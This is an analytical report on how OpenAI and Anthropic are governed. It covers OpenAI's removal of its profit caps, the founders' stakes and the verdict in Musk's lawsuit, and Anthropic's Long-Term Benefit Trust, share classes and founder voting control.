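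Altman would give up almost nothing under either method because he has no shares. The proposal may be good policy, but it isn't evidence of personal generosity. It could also be worth a lot to OpenAI, which needs the government's goodwill and would much rather give up 5 per cent than half. The government would also gain a financial interest in a company it is supposed to regulate.

### Protected or sold cheaply

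Those who think the deal protected the mission compare it with the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control of the business and the power to stop a release. The nonprofit kept both, and two attorneys general can now enforce new written conditions. Even Not For Private Gain, which considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, calls it "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. If the attorneys general had insisted on keeping the caps, investors could have withheld or reclaimed tens of billions of dollars, and a weaker OpenAI might have lost ground to companies not controlled by a nonprofit.

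Critics start from the 2019 structure instead, and by that standard the nonprofit did much worse. It already had control, so keeping it did not compensate the nonprofit for anything. In exchange for its claim to all profit above the caps, it received a quarter of the shares, a warrant and earlier access to money. OpenAI had also raised more than $13 billion from Microsoft alone while the caps were in place. The caps were plainly an obstacle to some investors, but nobody has shown that OpenAI had to remove them entirely rather than try to negotiate higher ones.

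The critics' comparison seems the better test of the price, because a seller should be paid for what it owned, not for what someone had threatened to take. On that basis, the price was probably too low if the nonprofit's directors believed what OpenAI says about the scale of the coming wealth. It was reasonable if they privately expected OpenAI to become an ordinary technology giant. The attorneys general got terms on control of safety decisions that are strong on paper, but the value of those terms depends on nine people who serve both the nonprofit and the company.

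Altman received no shares in the restructuring, and the direct gains from lifting the caps went to investors and employees, so the restructuring does not support the suspicion that he wanted to enrich himself at the charity's expense. But the plan he first backed would have ended the authority of the only body that had ever dismissed him. Either investors' demands or a wish for job security would be enough to explain that plan. He gave it up only after the attorneys general intervened, so his acceptance of the final terms is weak evidence that he welcomes answering to a nonprofit.

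## Musk v. OpenAI: what the founders wanted and what they hold

Altman held no OpenAI shares when the company abolished its profit caps, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, had a large stake. He first confirmed its size in May 2026, when questioned under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a source of private wealth. His lawyers obtained emails, notes of calls and Brockman's private journal from 2017, when the founders first argued over who would own and control a for-profit OpenAI.

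### The negotiation of 2017

By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever spent about six weeks that August and September discussing a new structure, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. All four were willing to have a for-profit company. On a call in September, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that OpenAI had to become "essentially philanthropic" but legally a corporation, and that keeping the "moral high ground" was vital. He wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form", and soon afterwards he created a public benefit corporation for OpenAI.

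The notes of that call appear in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a post OpenAI published three months before the trial. Musk's lawyers had quoted the words about philanthropy to suggest that he wanted OpenAI to remain a charity. The longer extract supports OpenAI on this point.

The founders could not agree on who would own the company. Altman testified that Musk first demanded 90 per cent of it and later asked for less, but still insisted on a majority (Taha, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*). According to OpenAI, Musk said that he needed and deserved most of the equity, that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, and that he needed full control because he had been burned in the past by not having it. When they discussed succession, he surprised the others by speaking of his children controlling AGI.

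These accounts come from Musk's opponents. OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that every important witness and all the documents supported Altman's version of events over Musk's, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Eddy was arguing for her client, but both sides agree that Musk wanted to be in charge.

Altman told the jury that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought AGI should not be "under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lower demand still conflicted with that principle, because even a bare majority would have let him choose the board. The principle was also convenient for Altman, since he and Musk had both wanted to be chief executive.

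Several other proposals followed. The table relies mainly on OpenAI's account.

| Date | Proposal | Who would have had control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | A public benefit corporation | Musk, with a majority of the shares | The others refused |
| Early October 2017 | Keep the nonprofit, with Brockman and Sutskever promising not to leave for some time | The nonprofit's board, with two more seats for Musk | Brockman and Sutskever never agreed |
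| Autumn 2017 | Merge OpenAI into Tesla, Musk's car company | Tesla | The others refused |
| January 2018 | Raise $10 billion by selling a new digital currency | The nonprofit, through a subsidiary | Both sides went off the idea within weeks |
| March 2019 | The capped-profit partnership | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI adopted it, a year after Musk had left |

Musk was also unhappy about money. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complained that he was supplying 70 per cent of the cash while other people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. At the end of January 2018 he told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the following month. OpenAI says that he encouraged them to try to raise billions without him, though he thought they had no chance of succeeding, and that he planned to build AGI at Tesla.

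### The line about $1 billion

Brockman thought through these choices in his journal. In one entry he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Then he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates the entry to August 2018, but Musk had left OpenAI by then, so the 2017 date in other reports must be right.

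Brockman told the jury that he had been facing "a fork in the road", according to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*. The founders could accept Musk's terms, or refuse, let him leave and set up their own company. Brockman said that if he could reach a billion dollars either way, he would not care about the money and could pick the work he would be happier doing. At another point he called the line an expression of "a frustration, not a plan", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*.

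Brockman's explanation is believable, but he admits that a personal fortune of $1 billion was one of the things he considered while helping to decide the future of a charity. No nonprofit could have paid him that much, so he had a strong financial reason to prefer a for-profit company. A for-profit company could still have been right for the mission, and Musk, who was already extremely rich, also thought OpenAI needed one.

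In November 2017, after a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that they truly wanted the "b-corp", meaning a for-profit with a public purpose. He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say, correctly, that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. He wrote, "The true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him.

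Musk's lawyers presented these lines as almost a confession. OpenAI replied that Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to accept Musk's October terms, and never did because they thought it would be deceptive to accept and then create a for-profit anyway. The notes support OpenAI's account, because someone who planned to deceive Musk would be unlikely to worry in private about lying to him.

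OpenAI's explanation is incomplete. Brockman wrote that converting without Musk would be wrong, and he did not limit this to cases where they had first accepted Musk's terms. In 2019 the remaining founders created a for-profit without him. Their best defence is that Musk had left voluntarily a year earlier, so they were no longer taking anything from him. In its post, OpenAI accuses Musk of cherry-picking but also leaves out part of the same entry, so readers of the post can't check the whole context either.

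### What the founders hold

Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into OpenAI, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). That is about 3.5 per cent of the company at its $852 billion valuation. Sutskever testified that he holds about $7 billion. Altman has no direct stake, and Musk has none because his $38 million was a gift. Of the four men who negotiated in 2017, Altman and Musk were the two who were already rich.

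In 2015 Brockman emailed Marissa Mayer, then the head of Yahoo, to ask for a contribution, and told her that he was giving $100,000 and Altman was giving $10 million. Brockman never made his promised donation. When Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked whether he had lied, Brockman disputed the word. Altman donated a total of $3.75 million.

Founders of ordinary start-ups also tend to earn their shares through work rather than buy them with cash, which is generally considered proper. OpenAI was different because its for-profit company began with assets from a charity that Brockman had a duty to serve. Molo accused him of building a "money-making machine" by moving those assets into the company. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Brockman answered that there was no sign OpenAI would ever succeed financially when he received his stake in 2018. Other reports date the grant to 2019, which was still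 years before ChatGPT's release.

According to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, Brockman also received a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, which manages Altman's private investments, as part of his early pay for working at OpenAI. He testified that Musk did not learn of the stake straight away, and that he and Altman disclosed it in 2017 when Musk asked. Musk and Altman both wanted to lead OpenAI, and the founders were then choosing between a company run by Musk and one without him. Musk had reason to want to know that Brockman had a financial tie to Altman, though Brockman might well have sided with Altman without it.

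Like Altman, Brockman has invested in Cerebras and Helion. He also has an interest in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. All three companies have signed major agreements with OpenAI. Brockman said he had taken part in OpenAI's discussions about the Cerebras and CoreWeave deals. He believed he had disclosed his stakes to Shivon Zilis, who was then on OpenAI's board and is the mother of four of Musk's children. Molo turned to Altman's outside holdings a week later.

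### The other $29 billion

Brockman had said he would have been "good" with a billion, so Molo asked why he had not given the remaining $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman replied that he and his colleagues had built OpenAI with "blood, sweat and tears" since Musk left, and that they had created the best-resourced nonprofit in history. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $200 billion that day. Molo repeated the question several times, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that Brockman "hasn't really answered the question". Sherwood News reported that Brockman eventually said he had asked Altman how to donate his money, and that Altman had promised to get back to him.

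Molo was asking why Brockman still wanted his shares. Hard work may explain why Brockman deserves them, but it doesn't answer that question, because a person can fairly earn $30 billion and still have no use for most of it.

Brockman could have given a better answer. The OpenAI Foundation already has far more than it can spend quickly, so another $29 billion might have sat there for years. He may plan to give the money away later, or think he can choose better causes himself.

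Brockman's gifts so far have been mostly political. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, each gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump, Fortune (2026) reported. Brockman has said that his political spending serves OpenAI's mission. In 2026 the couple also gave more than $5 million to a campaign for bald eagles in California. Gifts of $100 million would equal a third of one per cent of his stake in OpenAI.

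The political gifts are also hard to see as a sacrifice. If friendlier government policy raised OpenAI's value by 0.2 per cent, Brockman's shares would gain $60 million, more than the $50 million the couple gave to MAGA Inc. He may sincerely believe such policies are good for humanity, but a man who wanted only to protect his shares could have made the same gifts.

Whether Brockman gives away his shares is better evidence of his motives than it would be for most founders. Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors, so giving away shares would lose him money but no power to choose the board. He therefore can't say, as a founder with special voting shares might, that he has to keep them to protect the mission. He has kept nearly all of them, which suggests that he values the money, or at least the freedom to decide where it goes.

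### The claims and the remedies

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) summarised his complaint as alleging that Altman and Brockman had exploited his altruism to lure him into funding OpenAI. His amended complaint contained 26 claims. By trial, he was pursuing only two of them against OpenAI and its leaders, along with a related claim that Microsoft had helped them.

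The first claim was breach of charitable trust. A donor can give money on the binding condition that it be used for a particular charitable purpose. Musk had to show that his messages with Altman and Brockman had created such a condition, and that the two men had broken it. OpenAI's lawyers said that he had given the money without conditions, and that OpenAI had spent it as intended. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because she considered it "a toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake.

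The second claim, unjust enrichment, was that the defendants had gained wealth it would be unfair for them to keep. Molo argued that after 2019 the founders treated the nonprofit as a "shell" and moved its staff and intellectual property into the company. He said that after Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, OpenAI abandoned safety and openness and instead enriched investors and insiders.

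Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also wanted the defendants to hand over up to $134 billion, according to Fortune (2026), though some reports put the figure at $150 billion. The money would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm, not Musk.

### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. According to The American Bazaar (2026), OpenAI had argued that any harm he complained of happened before 2021. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the breach-of-trust claim.

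The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding. She adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Brockman's shares were an unjust gain. They also did not have to decide whether they believed the former directors who testified about Altman's honesty.

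Both sides have since made claims that go beyond the result. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", which no court has found. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the result confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, but the jury did not find that.

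Musk also complained that the judge had given people a licence to loot charities if they kept it quiet for a few years. This is a fair worry about time limits in general, because the public seldom knows what happens inside a charity. It applies less to OpenAI, which announced its capped-profit partnership in March 2019.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Molo wanted permission to appeal before the court dealt with the remaining claims. By 26 May, Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the case about competition law, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to reopen such questions.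 No ruling on an appeal appears to have followed by early December.

### Motives, diaries and fortunes

A private journal is better evidence of motive than a speech because the writer has no audience to impress. In his journal, Brockman wrote about becoming a billionaire and also worried about treating Musk dishonestly. The entries can't show how much either thought influenced him, because people write down ideas they later drop, and lawyers look for the most embarrassing extracts.

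An outsider could tell how much the money mattered only from a decision in which personal gain conflicted with the mission. In 2017 the two mostly didn't conflict. A for-profit company could raise the billions OpenAI needed for research and also make Brockman rich, so a founder would have wanted one whether he was devoted to the mission or greedy.

Brockman's later wealth is even weaker evidence of what he wanted at the time. Suppose that in 2018 a founder's stake had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth $30 billion and was otherwise worthless. Its average value would have been $30 million, or five years of the salary Google had offered Sutskever. Someone who cared only about money could have done about as well at Google, with much less risk. These odds are hypothetical, and Brockman may have thought his were better. He asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, so he presumably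 thought he might get there.

Musk's conduct also raises doubts about his altruism. He told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity", but in 2017 he had tried to obtain most of the shares in a for-profit version of OpenAI. OpenAI says that in early 2017 he asked it to send a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving software. Several OpenAI researchers spent significant time on the work, and Tesla then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. In 2023 Musk founded xAI, a for-profit competitor that is now part of SpaceX, which he controls.

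There is also evidence in Musk's favour. He gave $38 million of the less than $150 million that the nonprofit received from donors, and he got no shares for it. Any damages would have gone to charity. But $38 million was a small part of his fortune. Taking up to $134 billion from a competitor and removing its two leaders would also have helped xAI, whoever received the money.

OpenAI's lawyers attributed the lawsuit to jealousy and regret, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). Musk had good reason for regret, since a 51 per cent stake taken in 2017 would have been worth about $145 billion at the time of the trial, even if later investors had diluted it by two-thirds. Two days before the trial began, he asked Brockman about a settlement. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, and Musk replied that he and Altman would soon be "the most hated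 men in America". The judge did not let the jury see the message. Musk's reply sounds more like a grudge than concern for a charity, though someone who really had been cheated might also have written it.

Brockman doubted Musk's sincerity as early as November 2017. Musk was not going to put up billions of his own because he was saving for Mars, and Brockman asked in his journal why Musk would hold the money back if he really believed that AGI would come first and change everything. When Molo asked about the $29 billion, he used the same reasoning against Brockman, that people who believe what they say about AGI should be willing to spend their own fortunes on it. Neither Musk nor Brockman has spent as much of his own money on it as his statements would suggest.

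Musk meant to spend the money he wanted from OpenAI on a city on Mars, which he may regard as a gift to humanity, so "greed" is probably the wrong word for his motive. His wish for control is much easier to establish. According to Altman, Musk was willing to accept a smaller share of the company as long as it was large enough to let him run it.

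## Anthropic: a trust that picks the board and founders who hold the vote

In 2017 Musk wanted a majority of OpenAI's shares so that he could run it. Anthropic's seven founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, own about a tenth of Anthropic but have a majority of the general shareholder vote. Just before Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, it issued a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote to a company the founders own together. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who own no shares in Anthropic, has the power to choose most of the directors.

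### The trust and its members

Directors of a public benefit corporation have wide discretion, and if only shareholders elect them, they have an obvious reason to favour profit. Anthropic therefore changed who elects them by creating a special class of shares, Class T, at the close of a funding round and giving all of them to the trust. According to its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would affect people far beyond Anthropic.

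Class T shares pay nothing, but they let the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They can advise the company. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give them advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong.

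The trust has five seats. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, heads a think tank on national security, the Center for a New American Security. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The trust added the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs in October, according to Kahn (2026). The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus later that month.

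None of the four is best known for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI risk, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. People who have run large institutions may be good judges of executives, but they will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them to judge whether a model is dangerous, as OpenAI's directors depended on Altman.

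Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, and shareholders have no say. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the founders helped select the first trustees. Because each group of trustees picks the next, that first selection could shape the trust for a long time. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

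Trustees may not hold Anthropic shares directly, so they lose almost nothing if a decision halves the share price. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, calls the trustees "financially disinterested" on its cover. The cover does not describe the directors they elect that way, and those directors, unlike the trustees, vote at board meetings.

### Empty seats and unpublished rules

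The trust's shares at first let it elect some of the directors and were due to let it elect a majority by 2027, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and its appointees then seem to have held four of the seven board seats. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month.

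The trust had still not replaced Kreps on 7 October, when loops described the board. The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Shareholders had elected the other three: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei (his sister) and Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive had the casting vote if the board split evenly, unless he had a conflict of interest.

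For more than four months, while Anthropic prepared to go public, the trust lacked the board majority it was meant to provide. Only the trustees could fill the seat. Good directors are hard to recruit, and loops presumed that Kreps had left because of a conflict of interest, which the trustees may not have foreseen. But a tie would have left the decision to the executive the board was supposed to supervise.

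Critics also complained for years that they could not see the trust's rules. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) gives some grounds for this worry. It describes three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe" against them.

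The required supermajority was to grow as Anthropic gained experience of the trust and developed more powerful technology. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-written summary, puts it at 75 per cent of the relevant votes until November 2025, with an alternative route through majorities of the founders' and investors' shares. A trust on these terms could resist divided investors but was weakest when nearly all of them agreed, which is when the public would most need it to resist them.

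Anthropic attached its trust and founder agreements to the prospectus for its public share sale on 26 October, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Outsiders had waited three years to see them. Four days earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had still called the trust opaque and its rules undisclosed, in an article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

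### Five classes of shares

The prospectus divides Anthropic's shares into five classes. Only two of them carry any claim on the company's profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
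| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC, which holds one share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds one share | Elects and removes a majority of the board, and no general vote | None |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals, most other shareholder matters, and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, and her brother hold two of those three seats. Anthropic had not yet named the third director in September, according to a Reuters report that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

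The companies that supply Anthropic's chips and computing hold Class N shares, which have no votes. If they sell those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares convert to Class A, which has votes. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, into a Public Benefit Fund that it can use to give to charities or otherwise support its mission. The OpenAI Foundation has a fortune and also appoints a board, whereas Anthropic keeps its charitable money in the fund, which has no votes, and gives votes to a separate trust that has no money.

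Employees forfeit the new Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, Rijo reported. The stock carries no claim on profits, so they lose a vote but no money. OpenAI staff, by contrast, had to sign an exit agreement to keep their vested shares.

### How one share carries 50.1 per cent

The number of votes attached to the Class F share is not fixed. It adjusts so that

*Class F votes ÷ (Class F votes + Class A votes) = 50.1%*.

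If there were 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then sold another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 11.04 billion. Founders normally lose voting power when their company issues shares to raise money, but Anthropic's founders will not.

The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to cast the vote, so the Amodeis need at least two other members to agree with them.

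When the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose that one founder has left, the other six split three against three on a proposal, and Class A holders favour it by 70 to 30. The Class F votes then also divide 70 to 30, and the proposal passes. Founders who disagree therefore leave the decision to the other shareholders, which gives them a strong reason to settle their differences before the vote.

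A founder leaves the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed "for cause", according to the Reuters report. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that founders can give away as much as 98 per cent of their shares and keep their vote. The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. While exactly three remain, two people can direct a majority of the general vote.

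According to the Reuters report, which was based on an earlier copy of the prospectus, founders "or their successors" counted towards the minimum of three. If founders can pass on their places, the share could continue after their careers end. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. With seven directors, at most three would face election each year. Companies used to adopt such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers. The trust would still choose the majority, so a buyer who acquired every Class A share could not take over the board through elections alone.

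### A tenth of the company

Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, Lichtenberg reported from the prospectus, so the seven together own about 1.68 billion. The 846.8 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund were about 5 per cent of the company, which implies a total of roughly 16.9 billion. The founders' combined stake before the listing was therefore

*1.68 billion ÷ 16.9 billion = 9.9%*,

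or about 1.4 per cent each. The figure of 2 per cent for Dario Amodei in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* was probably rounded or out of date.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its base offering, and the price rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At about $97 a share, that valuation implies 18 billion shares. If the founders sold none of theirs, they now own about 9.3 per cent of the company between them. Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, or roughly two-thirds of Brockman's stake in OpenAI.

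The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Their votes would survive that and much larger gifts.

| Part of their shares the founders give away | Their share of the company | Their Class F vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 50.1% |
| 80% | 1.9% | 50.1% |
| 98% | 0.2% | 50.1% |

The founders can also vote their Class A shares. Even if every share in Anthropic were Class A, their 9.3 per cent would add almost 5 percentage points to the 50.1 per cent. The true figure is higher, because Class N shares have no votes. Rijo found that two charities that own Anthropic shares have also given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote them. Those votes hardly matter while the founders agree, but they would matter if the founders were deadlocked or after the Class F share had ended.

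Amodei was paid nearly $18 million for 2025, largely in shares and options. Anthropic's founders have never claimed to work for free, so outsiders have had less reason to look for hidden interests like those Molo found in Altman's case.

### Dismissing Dario Amodei

The directors elected by the trust could legally dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, about as easily as OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman in 2023. When all seven seats are filled, four directors are enough to dismiss him, and the trust elects four. The founders can't use their Class F shares to block this, because shareholders don't vote on who runs the company and the founders have no vote in the election of those four directors. The trust could also replace a director who wavered.

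Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would be easier for the board than dealing with the aftermath. He would still be a director, and the founders' majority could re-elect him. If his dismissal did not count as removal for cause, he would presumably also keep his place in the LLC. His sister would still chair the board, and the other founders would still run important parts of the company, such as Brown's work on computing and Olah's research.

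A threat of mass resignation brought Altman back to OpenAI. Anthropic's founders would lose more by carrying out such a threat, because a founder who quits leaves the LLC. If five quit, only two would remain and the Class F share would start to expire. They would still have up to 90 days to reach a settlement, however, and Altman's return took only five days.

Anthropic's founders also have a legal power that Altman and Brockman lacked. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would probably win the first vote but lose the dispute if most employees sided with Amodei. Its directors would do much better if they had first shown their evidence to the staff and at least some of the founders, which OpenAI's directors did not do.

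### A merger the trust opposes

Suppose the founders want to merge Anthropic with another company and the trustees think this would harm its mission. Under Delaware law, the board must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. The founders can be sure of winning the shareholder vote, but the trust's four directors can stop that vote from taking place. If instead the trust's directors wanted a merger and the founders did not, the Class F share would defeat it.

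The trust's veto depends on all four of its directors staying together, because the founders need only one of them to join the three directors the founders elect. The trustees could remove a director who sided with the founders if they found out in time, and the right to advance notice of large share transfers would help them find out.

An empty seat would be more dangerous, because the board could split three against three if the trust had only three directors in office. Under the rule that applied before the listing, Amodei would then have had the casting vote, unless the merger gave him a conflict of interest. The trust could have lost such a dispute because of the 2026 vacancy.

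A merger is also easier to block than a model release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has an express power to halt a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on such decisions. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. If the trust's directors considered a model dangerous and management wanted to release it, the directors could vote to forbid the release or threaten to dismiss the chief executive. But they would have to know about the danger beforehand, and Anthropic can release several models a year.

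### Removing the trust

The third dispute is about the trust itself. Before the listing, converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder, so loops reasoned that any way to abolish the trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Stokel-Walker found that changes under the new structure require substantial agreement among several parties.

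In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need the employees' consent to overrule the trustees. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' special shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

The Class F share changes the position of outside investors even more. Suppose shareholders could abolish the trust with 75 per cent of the general vote, Class F included. The founders would have 50.1 per cent of the vote and would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the Class A votes. At a threshold of 85 per cent, they would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 per cent of the Class A votes. Investors could not reach either threshold without the founders, because the Class A votes total only 49.9 per cent.

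In 2023, the trust's supporters had reason to fear that investors might one day join together against it. Investors would now need the founders' support to do that. This makes the trust safer from investors but more dependent on the goodwill of the founders, one of whom is the chief executive it may have to dismiss.

The employees' votes are hard to predict. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and some might side with trustees who wanted to delay a dangerous model. But their savings depend on the share price, and the founders are their managers. A secret ballot might let them express their real views more easily than OpenAI's staff could when they signed a public letter in 2023.

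### The case Anthropic makes, and its warnings to investors

Anthropic justifies the Class F share mainly by arguing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also wants protection from shareholders who care mostly about the next few years. As evidence that the company will give up revenue, its prospectus cites the limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and a decision not to develop image and video generators so that more computing power could go to research and safety.

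The founders made both choices before they had their special share, so they did not need it. They were then running a private company whose investors they had largely chosen. Shareholders who buy on a stock exchange may be less patient. Anthropic's shares are also now easy to sell, so employees can see every day what a cautious decision costs them.

In its prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned more plainly than most companies do that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. It also cautioned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests, even over the long term, and lower the value of their shares. The first day's trading suggests that these warnings bothered few buyers.

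Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus still plays down both the size of the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to look as normal as possible to investors. If he is right, a costly delay will surprise some shareholders despite the warnings. They could not outvote the founders, but they could sue, since about 24,000 shares at the offer price met Delaware's $2 million threshold. A shareholder who thought Anthropic was neglecting safety could sue on the same terms, though directors have strong legal protection against both kinds of suit.

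Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reported that the trust's power over the board gives Anthropic this status, and that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust is independent of the founders, but its control of the board allows a founder to help choose candidates. The harm is limited as long as the trustees find their own candidates rather than simply approving the committee's.

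Anthropic publishes more than the law requires because it has promised the public a yearly report on its mission. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a two-page commentary by the trust. A regular public statement lets the trustees raise an alarm without dismissing anyone, if they are willing to criticise the company in its own report.

### Pressure from suppliers

Anthropic's voting structure protects it from shareholders, but it also needs money and computing power from companies that have no votes. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing and has $131 billion in hand. It can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money.

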